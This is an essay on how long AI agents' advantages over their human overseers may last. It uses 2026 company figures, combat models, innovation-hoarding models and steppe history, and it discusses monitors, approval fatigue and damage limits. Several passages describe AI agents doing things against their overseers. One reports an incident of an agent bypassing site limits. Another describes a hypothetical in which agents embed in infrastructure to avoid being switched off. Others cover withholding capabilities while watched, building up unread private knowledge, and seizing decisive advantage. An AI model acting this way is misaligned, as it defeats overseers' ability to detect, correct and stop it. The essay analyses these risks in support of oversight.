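# How long AI agents' advantages over human overseers last, and what has ended such advantages in history

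## What counts as a durable advantage of AI agents over their overseers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking many actions with tools (running code, opening web pages, sending messages) with little human input between them. Its overseer is the person or organisation that is responsible for watching it and can, at least formally, correct or stop it. AI agents already act faster than their overseers, in larger numbers and in more places at once. How long these advantages last matters because an overseer can stop a harmful action only if it notices the action in time. Armies, empires and companies have held comparable advantages over their rivals, some for a few years and some for many centuries, and their history is part of the evidence on how long such advantages last.

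A researcher at OpenAI may start the working day by launching several coding agents, which write programs, run experiments and start other agents. By mid-October 2026 more than two thirds of the company's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT about OpenAI's own figures. Agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour "agent-workdays" per researcher each day, up from 3.1 in September. The October figure is about 46 hours, so a researcher who did nothing but supervise for eight hours would have roughly ten minutes for each hour that an agent ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that an agent-workday counts the time an agent runs, whether or not it achieves anything.

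### Speed, mobility and firepower in software

A capability advantage is a lasting difference in what two sides can do to or despite each other. An agent that gets past a reviewer once may just have been lucky, but agents that would get past the same reviewer most weeks have an advantage. Among soldiers, such a difference often comes from speed, mobility or firepower, and each of these has a rough counterpart in software.

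An AI agent's speed is the number of actions it takes per unit of time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and its monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions. If both figures describe the same agents, they made about 370 decisions a second, or one per agent every 80 seconds. A person could probably follow a single agent at that pace, except when a decision included several hundred lines of code. Reading all of the month's decisions at ten seconds each would occupy about 17,000 people full time.

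Mobility is the ease with which an agent can copy itself or act in many places. Hendrycks (2023) wrote in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that a human generation takes decades, while an AI system could copy its own code, with changes, as fast as the hardware allows. The number of agents running at once is a reasonable measure of mobility today, and those agents cost money to run. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People wanted these copies, but an agent that multiplied against its overseer's wishes would have to find its own computing power.

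Firepower is the effect per action multiplied by the number of agents. The effect per action depends heavily on what the overseer lets the agent access. Anthropic's engineers use "blast radius" to mean the damage a failing agent could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that a year earlier they would have refused Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine.

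In an April 2026 experiment, nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety research, proposing hypotheses, running tests and sharing findings in a common forum. They recovered 97% of the performance gap on the task after 800 cumulative hours, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two people working ordinary hours put in about 80 hours between them, so they recovered more per hour, though this comparison probably flatters them because the last part of such a gap tends to be harder to close than the first. The agents' advantage was their number and stamina, since nine agents working around the clock can put in 800 hours in less than four days.

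So the present advantage is more in quantity than in quality, and OpenAI's November figures are consistent with this. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but the rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers still thought they were better than the agents at choosing which ideas to test, though the iXBT report quotes one who was not at all sure this would last long.

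Any such snapshot soon goes out of date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon had already reached "at least" 16 hours when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* appeared in June 2026.

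Human attention has not grown to match. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission at each turn. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may have deserved approval, but the decline in attention is worrying. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic still called approval fatigue "a serious issue" in October 2026, when it described the safeguards of a newer agent, Claude Duet. Human review of code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*.

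Anthropic has responded by putting automated systems between the agents and their human overseers. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or a little over 21,000 in total, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* for Reuters. A separate system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. Comparing the agents with unaided humans would therefore be misleading, because the overseers have these tools. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a good deal, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

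### Four dates

An advantage's durability is the time from its first effective use until the other side matches it, counters it or makes it irrelevant. Measuring it requires four dates. The first effective use is when the holder gets a result that the other side could not prevent. The demonstration point is when others learn that the capability works, after which they can copy or counter it. The first effective answer is when somebody first reduces the advantage, and the end is when such answers are common enough that the holder can no longer rely on the advantage.

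Suppose a company's purchasing agents begin splitting large orders in March to keep each one below the amount that requires a manager's signature. An auditor notices in June. One department closes the loophole in July by checking weekly totals, and the last department does the same in December. The advantage lasted nine months. Treating the July fix as the end would give four months, and counting from the auditor's discovery would give six. Disagreements about how long a historical advantage lasted can come entirely from different choices of start and end dates.

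The delay between July and December in the example comes from diffusion, the spread of a capability by invention, purchase, theft or imitation. The capability spreading here is a countermeasure, a method that cancels an advantage without copying it. The delay between March and June is the detection lag, the time between an agent's harmful action and the overseer's discovery of it. This lag can be long. In 2026, Anthropic discovered on 28 September something that Claude had done on 18 July (Southern 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Until the overseer discovers the action, it has no reason to start work on a response.

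The dates need not always come in the same order. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released, and expected to release models of similar ability more widely once defenders had hardened critical systems. In such a case, people know about the capability before most of them can use it or be harmed by it, and a countermeasure may arrive before wider use. An advantage that has not ended has no fourth date. This is true of the advantage AI agents now hold, so its age so far gives only a minimum for its durability.

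### Ability, power and what remains afterwards

Arguments about whether an AI advantage will last often treat three questions as one, although answering yes to one does not settle the others. The questions are whether the gap in ability persists, whether the gap gives one side power over the other, and whether the result outlasts the gap.

Agents often have abilities they lack the power to use. Claude Duet, for example, may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even if its user approves, and the system keeps passwords out of its reach. Being faster would not help Duet do these things as long as the barriers held. An agent can also have power without being any cleverer than its overseer, because it gets its way if the overseer has stopped reading its requests. In a scenario Hendrycks labelled hypothetical, people hand over power well before anyone takes it from them. They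 check the work of AI systems carefully at first, but after months without a correction, companies drop the checks to save money, and competitors that keep them fall behind.

In the same scenario, what agents gain from an advantage could outlast the advantage itself. Some of the agents Hendrycks imagines embed themselves in power grids and financial systems, where switching them off would do great damage. People might later build tools that match those agents in every respect and still be unable to remove them.

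The most extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough for its holder to achieve complete domination if it chose to. The usual reference for the concept is chapter 5 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Under this definition, the advantage has to last only long enough for its holder to use it, so a short lead can matter as much as a long one.

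Whether AI could confer such a position is in dispute. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted published expert statements into three camps:

- The dominance doctrine answers yes to all three questions. AI that does AI research widens the leader's gap, the gap yields weapons that neutralise every rival's defences, and the leader then forbids rival programmes and so makes its position permanent.
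- The extinction doctrine accepts most of this but denies that any human being would be the one in control.
- The replacement doctrine expects AI to take over a great deal of human work without giving anyone the military means to prevail over everybody else.

Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the hope of a "durable advantage" for democracies, which is part of a debate about rival states. Of the three doctrines, only the extinction doctrine is mainly about agents and overseers. Proponents of the dominance doctrine assume that the operators of a superhuman system will keep it under control, and Amadori and colleagues add that even a state that won the race for such a system might not remain stable internally. Their paper is useful for seeing where people disagree, but it doesn't help in deciding who is right.

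### Six ways in which an advantage can end

- The other side copies the advantage, as an overseer does who puts equally fast agents to work on supervision.
- The other side counters it, for instance by storing passwords where no agent can read them.
- The other side outproduces the holder, so that a mass of people, money or machines outweighs a difference in quality.
- The other side recruits part of it, by winning over some of the soldiers, engineers or agents on whom it depends.
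- The other side restrains it, through rules against its use or control of supplies such as chips and electricity.
- The holder divides or decays, because its parts turn on one another or because it loses the skills and means that sustained the advantage.

Real cases mix these. Anthropic's monitor is a form of copying, since it also works at machine speed. An overseer who builds a monitor from the same model as the agents is also recruiting, at the risk that the monitor shares the agents' blind spots. People who review by hand seem unable to outproduce the agents, since one company's agents would need 17,000 readers. Duet's forbidden actions are a restraint. Restraints take away power without narrowing the gap in ability, so the advantage returns when somebody lifts the rule. If Hendrycks is right about competition, it gives companies a constant reason to do so.

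### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Because formal models derive their conclusions from stated assumptions, they can show under what conditions a lead grows, shrinks or becomes permanent, but not whether those conditions hold. Historical cases provide the four dates and show several of the six endings happening, sometimes over centuries. They are limited as evidence because both sides were human, with human lifespans and needs, and because people mostly remember the dramatic cases.

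Games between people and superhuman programs are the clearest evidence of whether a gap in ability persists, but they show almost nothing about whether the gap turns into power, because a chess program can only affect its opponent by winning at chess.

Deployed systems that have outrun their supervisors are the closest precedents for today's agents, and they show how long detection took and what countermeasures followed. But the record is short, and the companies concerned hold much of it. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public knowledge of automated AI research as almost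 wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and the existing evidence as insufficient for forecasting where such research is heading. People still make forecasts, which are the only evidence directly about the coming years. How much weight they deserve depends on how well the same methods, and where possible the same forecasters, have done before.

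## What formal models say about whether a lead lasts

AI agents currently have a greater advantage over their overseers in numbers and endurance than in thinking. Military theorists have long studied this kind of mismatch, and teachers of tactics still use a model that Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, developed during the First World War. His model takes the quality of each side as given. Later models address how one side gains an advantage in quality and when it should reveal its capabilities.

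### Lanchester's laws of combat

Suppose that A units fight B units. In each unit of time, every unit on the first side disables α enemies and every unit on the second side disables β, so α and β measure quality. All units can see and hit one another, and no reinforcements arrive. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes the right-hand sides equal, since both become −αβAB. So αA² and βB² fall at the same speed, and the difference between them never changes:

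αA² − βB² = constant

If the constant is positive, B reaches zero first and A wins. Under this rule, called the square law, numbers matter more than quality because each extra unit adds to its own side's fire and gives the enemy one more target.

The square law suits direct fire at visible targets. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns a linear law to the hand-to-hand fighting of ancient armies and to modern indirect fire. Spearmen in a line can fight only the men in front of them, so extra men at the back do nothing until somebody falls. Gunners who shell a wood blindly hit more when there are more enemies in it, which makes the losses dA/dt = −βAB and dB/dt = −αAB. Multiplying the first of these by α and the second by β again makes the right-hand sides equal, and the result is:

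αA − βB = constant

If 100 units of quality 4 fight 250 units of quality 1, the square law gives the smaller force a strength of 4 × 100² = 40,000 and the larger one 250² = 62,500. The larger force wins with 150 units left, the square root of the 22,500 difference. Numbers count for less under the linear law, which gives strengths of 400 and 250. The smaller force then wins with 37.5 units left, the difference of 150 divided by its quality of 4.

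The better side can therefore gain a lot by choosing how to fight. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows that splitting the larger force into N parts and fighting them one after another divides its strength by N. If the 100 could fight the 250 as two successive groups of 125, they would win with about 47 left, even under the square law. An overseer who makes all risky actions wait at a single approval point does something similar, because a thousand agents then have to come through one at a time. This works only until approval fatigue sets in and the approver stops reading the requests.

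### Cheap drones against better ones

In January 2026 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026). The report uses the square law to examine the first of these competitions, between quantity and quality. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, it compares 300 excellent autonomous fighter jets, each able to destroy nine opponents for every loss, with 950 simpler drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. The break-even number is 900 drones.

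The ninefold advantage is based on the Me 262, a German jet fighter that was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. The study treats this as about the largest advantage one advanced air force can expect over another. Under the square law, three times as many aircraft cancel a ninefold advantage, so the cheaper fleet also costs less overall if each of its aircraft costs less than a third as much. ScienceBlog puts the cost of a crewed Chinese J-20 at 4.7 times that of a robotic fighter. That is well above the required factor of three, although the comparison slightly favors the drones because the better jets in the scenario are also uncrewed. Under the linear law, the ratio would have to exceed nine, so winning with drones would cost more.

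So a lot depends on whether the square law describes air combat. In *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014) examined several air campaigns, including the Battle of Britain and the Falklands, and concluded that air combat does not follow a tactical square law. They instead found an asymmetry between attack and defence, in which a defending force could be effective without large numbers as long as it deterred several opponents at once.

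The fit with land battles is also poor. MacKay points out that this is partly to be expected, since the battles with good records tend to be strings of small engagements. He also describes a general version in which the exponent on numbers can take any value, with 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. One analysis of a range of battles implies an exponent of 0.7, at which numbers matter less than quality. The outcomes of both examples change with the exponent:

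| Exponent | 100 of quality 4 against 250 of quality 1 | 300 jets of quality 9 against 950 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The 250 win, 150 left | Drones win, 304 left |
| 1 | The 100 win, 37.5 left | Jets win, 194 left |
| 0.7 | The 100 win, about 40 left | Jets win, about 199 left |

The 250 win only if the exponent is above about 1.5, and the drones win only if it is above 1.9. RAND's example is therefore close to the most favourable case for numerical superiority. A somewhat larger drone fleet would make the result more robust, and it might be affordable if drones were cheap enough.

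Lanchester's equations leave out chance, which is why ScienceBlog can add that the swarm wins "every time". *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) adds chance to the model. To win, the weaker side must at some moment draw level, after which either side has about an even chance. Its probability of winning is therefore about half its probability of ever drawing level. An upset is much easier to imagine when the strengths are as close as 810,000 and 902,500 than when the margin is wide.

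### From winning a battle to keeping a lead

Lanchester's laws predict who wins a single battle, so using them to estimate how long an advantage lasts requires an added assumption about growth. Suppose that two sides start with equal numbers, one has nine times the quality, and the other doubles its relative numbers every two years. To draw even, the growing side needs three times as many units under the square law, which takes 3.2 years, and nine times as many under the linear law, which takes 6.3 years. When the sides start with equal numbers and the doubling time is constant, an advantage in quality always lasts half as long under the square law as under the linear law.

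In supervision, the agents are the side growing in number, and the human reviewers' better judgement corresponds to quality in Lanchester's model. That judgement should therefore offset the agents' numbers for longer where their actions reach reviewers one by one than where many agents can act on the same system at once. The comparison is imperfect because agents do not destroy reviewers, and because a user can replace a stopped agent within seconds, whereas Lanchester's forces get no reinforcements.

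Lanchester's basic equations also leave out concealment. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes Deitchman's "ambush" version, in which a hidden side aims at visible targets while the other side can only fire into an area. The hidden side becomes harder to hit as its numbers fall. Overseers who know that something is wrong somewhere in a million agent decisions are like the side firing into the area.

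Heitzenrater and colleagues also examined the competition between hiding and finding. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that coordinates decoys, fakes radio traffic and times troop movements for the gaps in satellite coverage. They argue that finding is hard partly because combining data from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But this applies to the hardest cases, and a rough picture may be enough. They argue more convincingly that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have. If that favours hiders in war, it also favours an agent with something to hide, unless the overseer controls what the agent can see and do.

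In the competition over command, the study predicts that armies will keep combining central goals with local decisions, since headquarters and forward units know different things. In cybersecurity, it predicts that AI will help defenders by removing flaws from software before release. But an attacker who took over an AI security monitor could get into everything it protects, so overseers have reason not to depend on a single monitor.

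### Hoarded innovations

An outnumbered side can try to increase its lead in quality. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single project could keep doing this against the rest of the world without inventing more than all the others combined, which a common objection says it would have to do. A soft takeoff is a rapid but continuous growth in AI ability, shared among many projects. Even in such a world, he put the chance that one project or one AI would gain the ability to dominate everybody else at 30% or more.

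In his model, several projects make innovations, each at its own rate, and decide whether to publish them or keep them secret. Each project can use everything published, plus its own secrets. In an example with made-up numbers, nine projects each make 10 innovations a year, publishing 5 and keeping 5 secret, while a tenth makes 12 a year and publishes none. After ten years, the nine have published 450 innovations in total. Each of them can use 500, including its own 50 secrets, while the tenth can use 570. The tenth project's lead over each rival grows by 7 innovations a year, although it makes fewer than one in eight of all the innovations.

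In this simple form of the model, the lead grows at a steady pace. If having more innovations also helps a project produce new ones faster, as it might when AI does AI research, the lead grows at an increasing pace.

How large a lead would have to be is a separate question, and Kokotajlo approached it through the Elo rating, which chess players use to compare their strength. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

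1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 400 points this is 1/1.1, or about 91%. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, and that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships. These ratings are guesses, as he more or less admits. Chess ratings summarise many games between real opponents, and 1939 never fought 1910.

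If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough. Kokotajlo thought a leading project's lead might shrink from a year to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. But at 10 to 100 times the pace, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years, and it reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. His scenario therefore requires faster progress than it appears to, unless he meant that the pace would by then have risen beyond 100-fold.

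### What could shrink the hoard

Leaks are the most obvious problem for a leader that keeps its innovations secret. Suppose an innovation stays secret for two years on average. Eventually old secrets leak as fast as the leader makes new ones, and its stock of secrets stops growing at about two years' worth of research. If research becomes ten times as fast and secrets still last two years, that stock grows to 20 years' worth of research at the original pace, but if leaks also become ten times as fast, it stays at two.

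Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up only a little, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. England, however, tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project is easier to keep from leaking than an economy, which seems right, though he said he was not especially confident. His model has innovations leaking one at a time, but a thief who copied a finished AI system would get thousands of them at once.

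A project also needs money, and selling a product tends to reveal how it works. In 2019 he thought that investors, a parent company or a government could fund a secretive leader for about five years. How plausible this is depends partly on how expensive the research becomes.

The other projects could also form a coalition. If the nine in the example shared their secrets, each could use 900 innovations and the tenth would fall behind. Kokotajlo replies that AI research is harder to pool than trade, because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition is just another project, which could itself gain a decisive strategic advantage. That may be true, but the dominant project would then be the coalition rather than the original leader, and more people would be involved in its decisions.

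Readers of the essay also objected that the Germany of 1939 depended on fuel, steel and trade that the world of 1910 could not have supplied in the necessary quantity or quality. Its tanks could have advanced freely only until they ran out of petrol. Even if Germany had captured western Europe's industry first, that industry was 30 years behind as well. A project with a four-month lead in AI would likewise need chips, electricity and factories, many of which others own. An advantage in weapons does not guarantee success even when supplies hold out. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, its opponents' most serious weapons dated largely from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the United States still suffered a political defeat.

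Both objections are about whether a gap in ability turns into power. They do little to weaken the claim that the gap itself can grow, which depends most on how long secrets last. The same applies inside a single company. Kokotajlo was worried less about people seizing power than about an AI in the leading project doing so. Such an AI could build up a hoard of knowledge without hiding anything, because whatever agents have worked out and no person has read is in effect private to the agents. Overseers can reduce this hoard by reading the agents' work, or by using tools that summarise it reliably, without having to do research as fast as the agents.

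### When to hold a weapon back

A leader can also withhold an invention. Blanken and Lepore (2011), in *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology*, modelled a contest in which each state can introduce a new military technology, match its rivals' level or withdraw. A state may choose any level up to the best it can make. They found that a state with a significant lead should sometimes withhold new technology and release it only to trump a rival's efforts. They developed the idea from what Admiral Jackie Fisher, the British naval reformer behind HMS Dreadnought, called "plunging".

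In a hypothetical case, a navy has the best ships in the world, and its rival needs six years to match them. The navy also has a design for a far better ship, which the rival could copy within four years of seeing it. If the navy launches the new ship now, its lead ends in four years. If it waits six years, its lead lasts ten, and the rival will have spent its money on a fleet that is already out of date.

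Waiting also has risks, because the navy must be able to manage with its old ships in the meantime and must know what its rival is doing. If the new ship takes three years to build and the navy learns of a similar foreign ship only a year before that ship's launch, the navy will be behind for two years. A state with a small lead or poor intelligence about others therefore has less to gain from waiting. Blanken's *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (2017) recommends that the US military develop new technology more slowly to discourage dangerous rivals.

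The argument implies that the leader can partly choose the demonstration point. An outsider who judges a lead by what the leader has shown may therefore underestimate it, and a lead that seems to have ended can suddenly reappear. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview is not quite an example, because announcing what the model could do was already a demonstration.

To withhold its best methods in this way, an AI agent would have to plan for later opportunities and recognise when people were watching. Blanken and Lepore's model assumes that states do both, so its result is not evidence that AI agents would. It does suggest that overseers should be careful about assuming an agent lacks a capability because they haven't seen it. Overseers can use the same strategy by keeping some of their checks secret, so that agents can't prepare for them.

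### Harm before an overseer intervenes

An overseer who is much slower than an agent can still limit the damage if the agent's mistakes are small, easy to notice or easy to undo. The following formula shows how these possibilities compare. It is the author's own arithmetic, with invented figures, and not a published model:

harm before intervention = action rate × harm per action × (detection lag + response time)

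Response time here means the time from discovering the problem to stopping the agent. Suppose a faulty customer-service agent starts paying $20 refunds to people who are owed nothing. It pays one every 80 seconds, which comes to 45 refunds, or $900, an hour. Somebody notices after 10 hours and needs another 2 hours to shut the agent down. The loss is $900 × 12 = $10,800.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
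| None | $10,800 |
| Agent works at half speed | $5,400 |
| Somebody notices after 1 hour instead of 10 | $2,700 |
| Shutdown takes 12 minutes instead of 2 hours | $9,180 |
| The company can recover nine refunds in ten | $1,080 |

Halving the agent's speed halves the loss, but it also halves the useful work the agent does on days when nothing is wrong. Noticing faults sooner doesn't reduce useful work, except through false alarms. Making refunds recoverable is better still. If the company held each refund for more than 12 hours before paying it, the overseer could cancel every faulty one. The agent could then work a thousand times as fast without losing any money, provided that the cancellations were automatic too.

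Response time limits how much earlier detection can help. Even if somebody noticed the fault immediately, the 2-hour shutdown would still cost $1,800, a sixth of the original loss. Perfect detection can therefore compensate for at most a sixfold increase in the agent's speed. Beyond that, the overseer must speed up the shutdown, limit the agent's rate of action or reduce the harm per action. Once detection takes only 10 minutes, a better detector saves less than 8% of the remaining loss, and the money would be better spent on stopping the agent faster.

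Slowing the agent also helps more with some kinds of review than others. A reviewer who reads a fixed number of actions an hour falls further behind as the agent speeds up, so slowing the agent reduces the harm in proportion. An automated check that samples one action in a hundred will find a run of faulty refunds after about a hundred of them, whatever the agent's speed. Here, slowing the agent reduces only the harm done after detection, while overseers respond, and sampling more actions helps more.

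A monitor that screens actions before they happen can do better than either. If it recognises nine faulty refunds in ten and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses the first three is one in a thousand. But its misses may not be independent. A monitor that can't recognise this particular kind of faulty refund would let all of them through, and the detection lag would go back to 10 hours. Estimating the expected harm from a monitor's average success rate would therefore be risky.

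The formula assumes a constant number of agents, and early detection becomes much more important if the agents can multiply. If the faulty agent copies itself and the number of agents doubles every three hours, the loss after 12 hours is about $58,400 instead of $10,800. Noticing the fault after 5 hours instead of 10 then avoids 73% of the loss, compared with 42% for a single agent. Making every agent half as fast still avoids only 50%, or more if it also slows the copying.

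When a single action does all the harm, such as sending a password to a stranger, the detection lag and the response time hardly matter, because the action is complete before anybody notices. Replacing the password afterwards makes the leak less useful but does not undo what the stranger has already done with it. The only safe approach is to make such an action impossible, as Claude Duet's barriers are meant to do.

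## Mounted archers and settled states: a mobility advantage that lasted two thousand years

Lanchester's equations describe two forces that stay and fight until one is gone, but steppe nomads seldom fought like that because they could ride away. From the seventh century BC until the 1750s, herders who shot from horseback could raid neighboring farming states and sometimes conquer them, while those states could rarely strike back with lasting effect. This was probably the longest-lasting military advantage on record, and it came mainly from mobility.

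The steppe is a belt of grassland, too dry for most crops, that runs from Ukraine to Mongolia. Chase (2003), in *Firearms*, estimates that no more than two million people lived in Mongolia in 1206, when Chinggis Khan united its tribes. China probably had more than a hundred million. If both had sent the same share of their people to a single battle under the square law, each Mongol would have had to be worth 2,500 Chinese soldiers. The Mongols conquered China anyway, over about seventy years and with many non-Mongol troops, partly because they never had to fight such a battle.

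### How the riders fought

Mongol mothers tied their infants to a board behind the saddle. Children had their own horse at three and a small bow at four or five. In the great hunts, adults encircled the game and tightened the ring for up to three months without letting an animal through, which also trained them to surround an army. Women and children could look after the tents and flocks on their own, so every man could go to war.

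Each nomad warrior brought a string of horses and could switch to a fresh one when his mount tired. Scouts rode ahead in every direction, according to Chase, and the main force then shot at the enemy from a distance. If that didn't work, the riders pretended to flee. Pursuers tend to lose their formation as the faster horses pull ahead of the slower ones, and the nomads could then turn and ambush them. Sometimes the nomads left a region entirely and came back once its defenders had relaxed. As long as there was grass and water, they needed no supply wagons, because they could live on dried milk, dried meat, game and the blood of their horses.

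Mounted archers could also coordinate over long distances. When the Mongols invaded Hungary in 1241, several armies crossed the mountains by different passes within days of each other, according to HistoryNet. A defender who marched against one army left the country open to the others.

An enemy who wanted to retaliate had little to attack. When Darius I of Persia pursued the Scythians north of the Black Sea in about 513 BC, their king told him, according to Herodotus, that they had no towns or crops to defend and so no reason to hurry into battle. Nomads' families and flocks were vulnerable because they moved only a few miles a day, but an army first had to find them on a very large plain.

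All this depended on unity among the nomads. A tribe could not cross another tribe's pastures without risking a fight, and warriors who rode far into farming country left their own flocks exposed to raids by other nomads. Once united, the tribes could destroy neighbours they had only been able to harass before.

### What lasted and what did not

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| c. 513 BC | The Scythians retreat before Darius until he gives up |
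| 200 BC | The Xiongnu, from the steppe north of China, surround the first Han emperor, who then buys peace |
| AD 311 | A Xiongnu dynasty that arose inside China captures the capital, Luoyang |
| 1055 | Seljuk Turks enter Baghdad |
| 1206–1279 | The Mongols unite and conquer much of Asia, ending with southern China |
| 1449 | Western Mongols capture an emperor of China's Ming dynasty |
| 1552–1556 | Russia conquers Kazan and Astrakhan, two successor states of the Mongol empire |
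| 1696 | The Qing, China's last dynasty, defeat Galdan, ruler of the Dzungars of western Mongolia |
| 1755–1759 | The Qing destroy the Dzungar state and take over its territory |

The advantage lasted about 2,400 years if measured from the Scythians, and a little under 2,000 if measured from the Xiongnu. These figures are for a way of fighting, and no single people held the advantage for nearly that long. The Mongol empire, which Chinggis Khan founded in 1206, had lost central control by 1260. When one steppe power collapsed, another usually took over its pastures, so even after a Chinese official saw his enemies destroyed, his successors could face the same problem.

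The nomads' ability to conquer also depended on the unity of the tribes, while their ability to escape conquest was much more constant. Turks who moved into the Middle East from the tenth century onwards gave up that second ability, because they could no longer withdraw to the open steppe. Yet Mongols or Turks founded practically every major Muslim dynasty between North Africa and India from the eleventh century into the nineteenth. Chase gives three reasons for their power, which by then rested on much more than archery. They had the horses, they controlled the animals and routes that trade between cities depended on, and only they could hold together the region's scattered patches of farmland.

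### Why farmers could not simply copy it

Settled rulers recognized the advantage of mounted archers early. In 307 BC, King Wuling of Zhao, a state in northern China, ordered his soldiers to wear trousers and learn to shoot from horseback. This gave him a useful cavalry, but later, larger states struggled to copy the method on the scale they needed.

The first difficulty for settled states was getting enough horses. Land that fed a horse could often feed several people if planted with grain, so a densely populated state gave up a lot of food to keep pasture. In some areas the early Ming set aside horse pastures up to five times as large as the farms that fed their soldiers. A state could buy horses instead, but the main sellers were the nomads. Horses also died quickly on campaign. According to the Han historian Sima Qian, the armies that attacked the Xiongnu in 119 BC took 140,000 horses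 with them and brought back fewer than 30,000. The Han won, but they could not sustain such losses often.

Skill was harder to acquire than horses, because a peasant conscripted at twenty had missed the years in which a nomad learned to ride and shoot. William of Rubruck, a friar who visited the Mongols in 1253, thought diet and habit were the main obstacle instead. He told the king of France that peasants willing to travel and eat as the Mongols did could conquer the whole world.

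The third difficulty, and in the end the most important, was food. Chase writes that settled peoples did not strike back more often because "armies have to eat." In about AD 11, the Chinese general Yan You calculated that a soldier needed 18 measures of dried grain for 300 days, which only an ox could carry, and that the ox needed another 20 measures for itself. More than half the load therefore fed the ox. In his experience the oxen died within 100 days anyway, leaving grain that the men could not carry, so the nomads only had to keep away until the army went home.

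### Walls, payments and hired riders

Since they could neither copy the nomads nor catch them, settled states looked for ways to live with them. Most tried several at once.

Walls slowed raiders and made it harder for them to escape with stolen animals. The early Ming emperors led armies as far as Lake Baikal without destroying the Mongols, and after 1450 their successors switched to walls, garrisons and controls on trade. Mongols under Altan Khan still got through in 1550 and plundered the outskirts of Beijing. According to Upshur's 2009 review of *China Marches West*, the cost of building walls and keeping large garrisons exhausted the treasury and contributed to the peasant revolts that ended the dynasty.

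Paying the nomads was often cheaper than fighting them. In 1005 the Song dynasty agreed to give the Khitans, who ruled much of the eastern steppe, 100,000 ounces of silver and 200,000 bolts of silk a year. The amounts later rose, but the peace held for more than a century. In 1571 the Ming gave Altan Khan a title and trading rights, and large raids on his part of the frontier mostly stopped. Payment worked less well for the Han. The Xiongnu accepted silk and grain from them from 198 BC onwards but continued to raid.

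An emperor who paid a strong khan also helped preserve the unity that made the khan dangerous. As Chase explains, nomads needed goods from farms and workshops, and a steppe leader kept his followers by handing out such goods. Leaders with nothing to give could see their confederations collapse. But if the emperor stopped paying, he gave the khan a reason to raid.

Hiring nomads was militarily the most effective method, because it provided a state with riders who had trained since childhood. It was also the most dangerous for the employer:

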